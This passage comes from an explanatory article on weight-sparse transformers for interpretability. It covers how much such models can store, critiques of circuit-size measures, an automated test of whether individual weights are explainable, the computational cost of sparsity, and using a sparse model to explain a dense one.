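Going from 10 million to 1 billion total weights raises the limit by about a third. Doubling the number of nonzero weights nearly doubles it. The nonzero count therefore mostly determines how much a sparse model can store, and the total count adds a smaller amount that grows with its logarithm. (The true limit is a little lower, since some arrangements only reorder the neurons and compute the same function.)

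As in the first section, a wider model can copy a narrower one by leaving its extra neurons unconnected, so its approximation error can't be higher when both have the same number of nonzero parameters. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that widening their models lowered the loss. But they didn't measure how many bits their models store. Trained dense models store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, well below the 16 available, so sparse models may also fall far short of the limits in the table.

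### What a pruning mask can add

Choosing which parts of a network to keep can encode a lot of information, even when nobody trains the weights. Drori cites earlier work that got good results on image tasks this way, using networks with random weights. The search for a circuit also chooses what to keep. Selecting 30 nodes out of 10,000, for example, takes about 290 bits, more than the 208 bits in the 13-parameter adapter. The search might therefore build a solution that the model itself doesn't use.

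To test this, Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". The search found circuits of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the examples used for the search, the two people were always opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed by looking at either name. The full model gave the right answer 81 percent of the time when both people were the same sex, so it couldn't have relied only on the second name. Many of the circuits almost always got these cases wrong.

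Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values. Drori now suspects that averages would have been more faithful to the model, so the objection may apply less strongly to the original results. Gao and colleagues also found that removing a circuit from the full model badly hurt the model's performance on the task. The model therefore needs those nodes, but they could still do something different in the full model than in the circuit. Drori's results are evidence against using circuit size as the only measure of readability, but not against training sparse models.

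### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to measure readability is to check whether individual weights have a simple explanation, without choosing a task first. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this automatically. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a digit".

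A good rule should cover the places where the weight matters and leave out the rest. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.0001, the rule recovers 90 percent of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply cuts the increase to 0.0008, those places account for 20 percent of the effect. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

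The strictest version of the test required a weight's average score to pass reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Weights | Pass on one new sample | Pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model | dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

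Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, since they have the same architecture and learned from the same stories. The percentages cover only nonzero weights, sampled from the feed-forward layers. (The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which doesn't match its main table.)

One neuron in the code model seems to detect numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and their rules separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. This separation isn't visible in the neuron's overall activity.

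Most nonzero weights failed the test, even in the sparse models. Some may have failed because the rules could use only nearby tokens and couldn't express ideas such as whether a word refers to a person. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but this count includes the weights that are zero. If 99 percent of a model's weights are zero and 15 percent of the nonzero weights pass, about 99.15 percent of all its weights have an explanation. If none of the nonzero weights passed, the figure would still be 99 percent.

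### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors work fastest on solid blocks of numbers, so scattered nonzero weights waste most of their capacity. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but not close it. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models readable.

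The explanations cover very little. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and worked through them by hand, which took about a day each. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

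Current dense models are far larger. Even the smallest Qwen3 model has 600 million parameters, and the largest model of known size in Li's test of obscure facts has 1.6 trillion. At the full 27.4 bits per weight from the table above, a sparse model with 50 million nonzero weights could store at most about 1.4 billion bits, a tenth of Allen-Zhu and Li's upper estimate for the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. At 2 bits per nonzero weight, it would store 100 million bits.

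Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the best dense ones, so they also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to perform similar computations, with connecting layers that translate between their internal signals. They changed the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to resemble the one for single quotation marks, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change on a second task, predicting whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.
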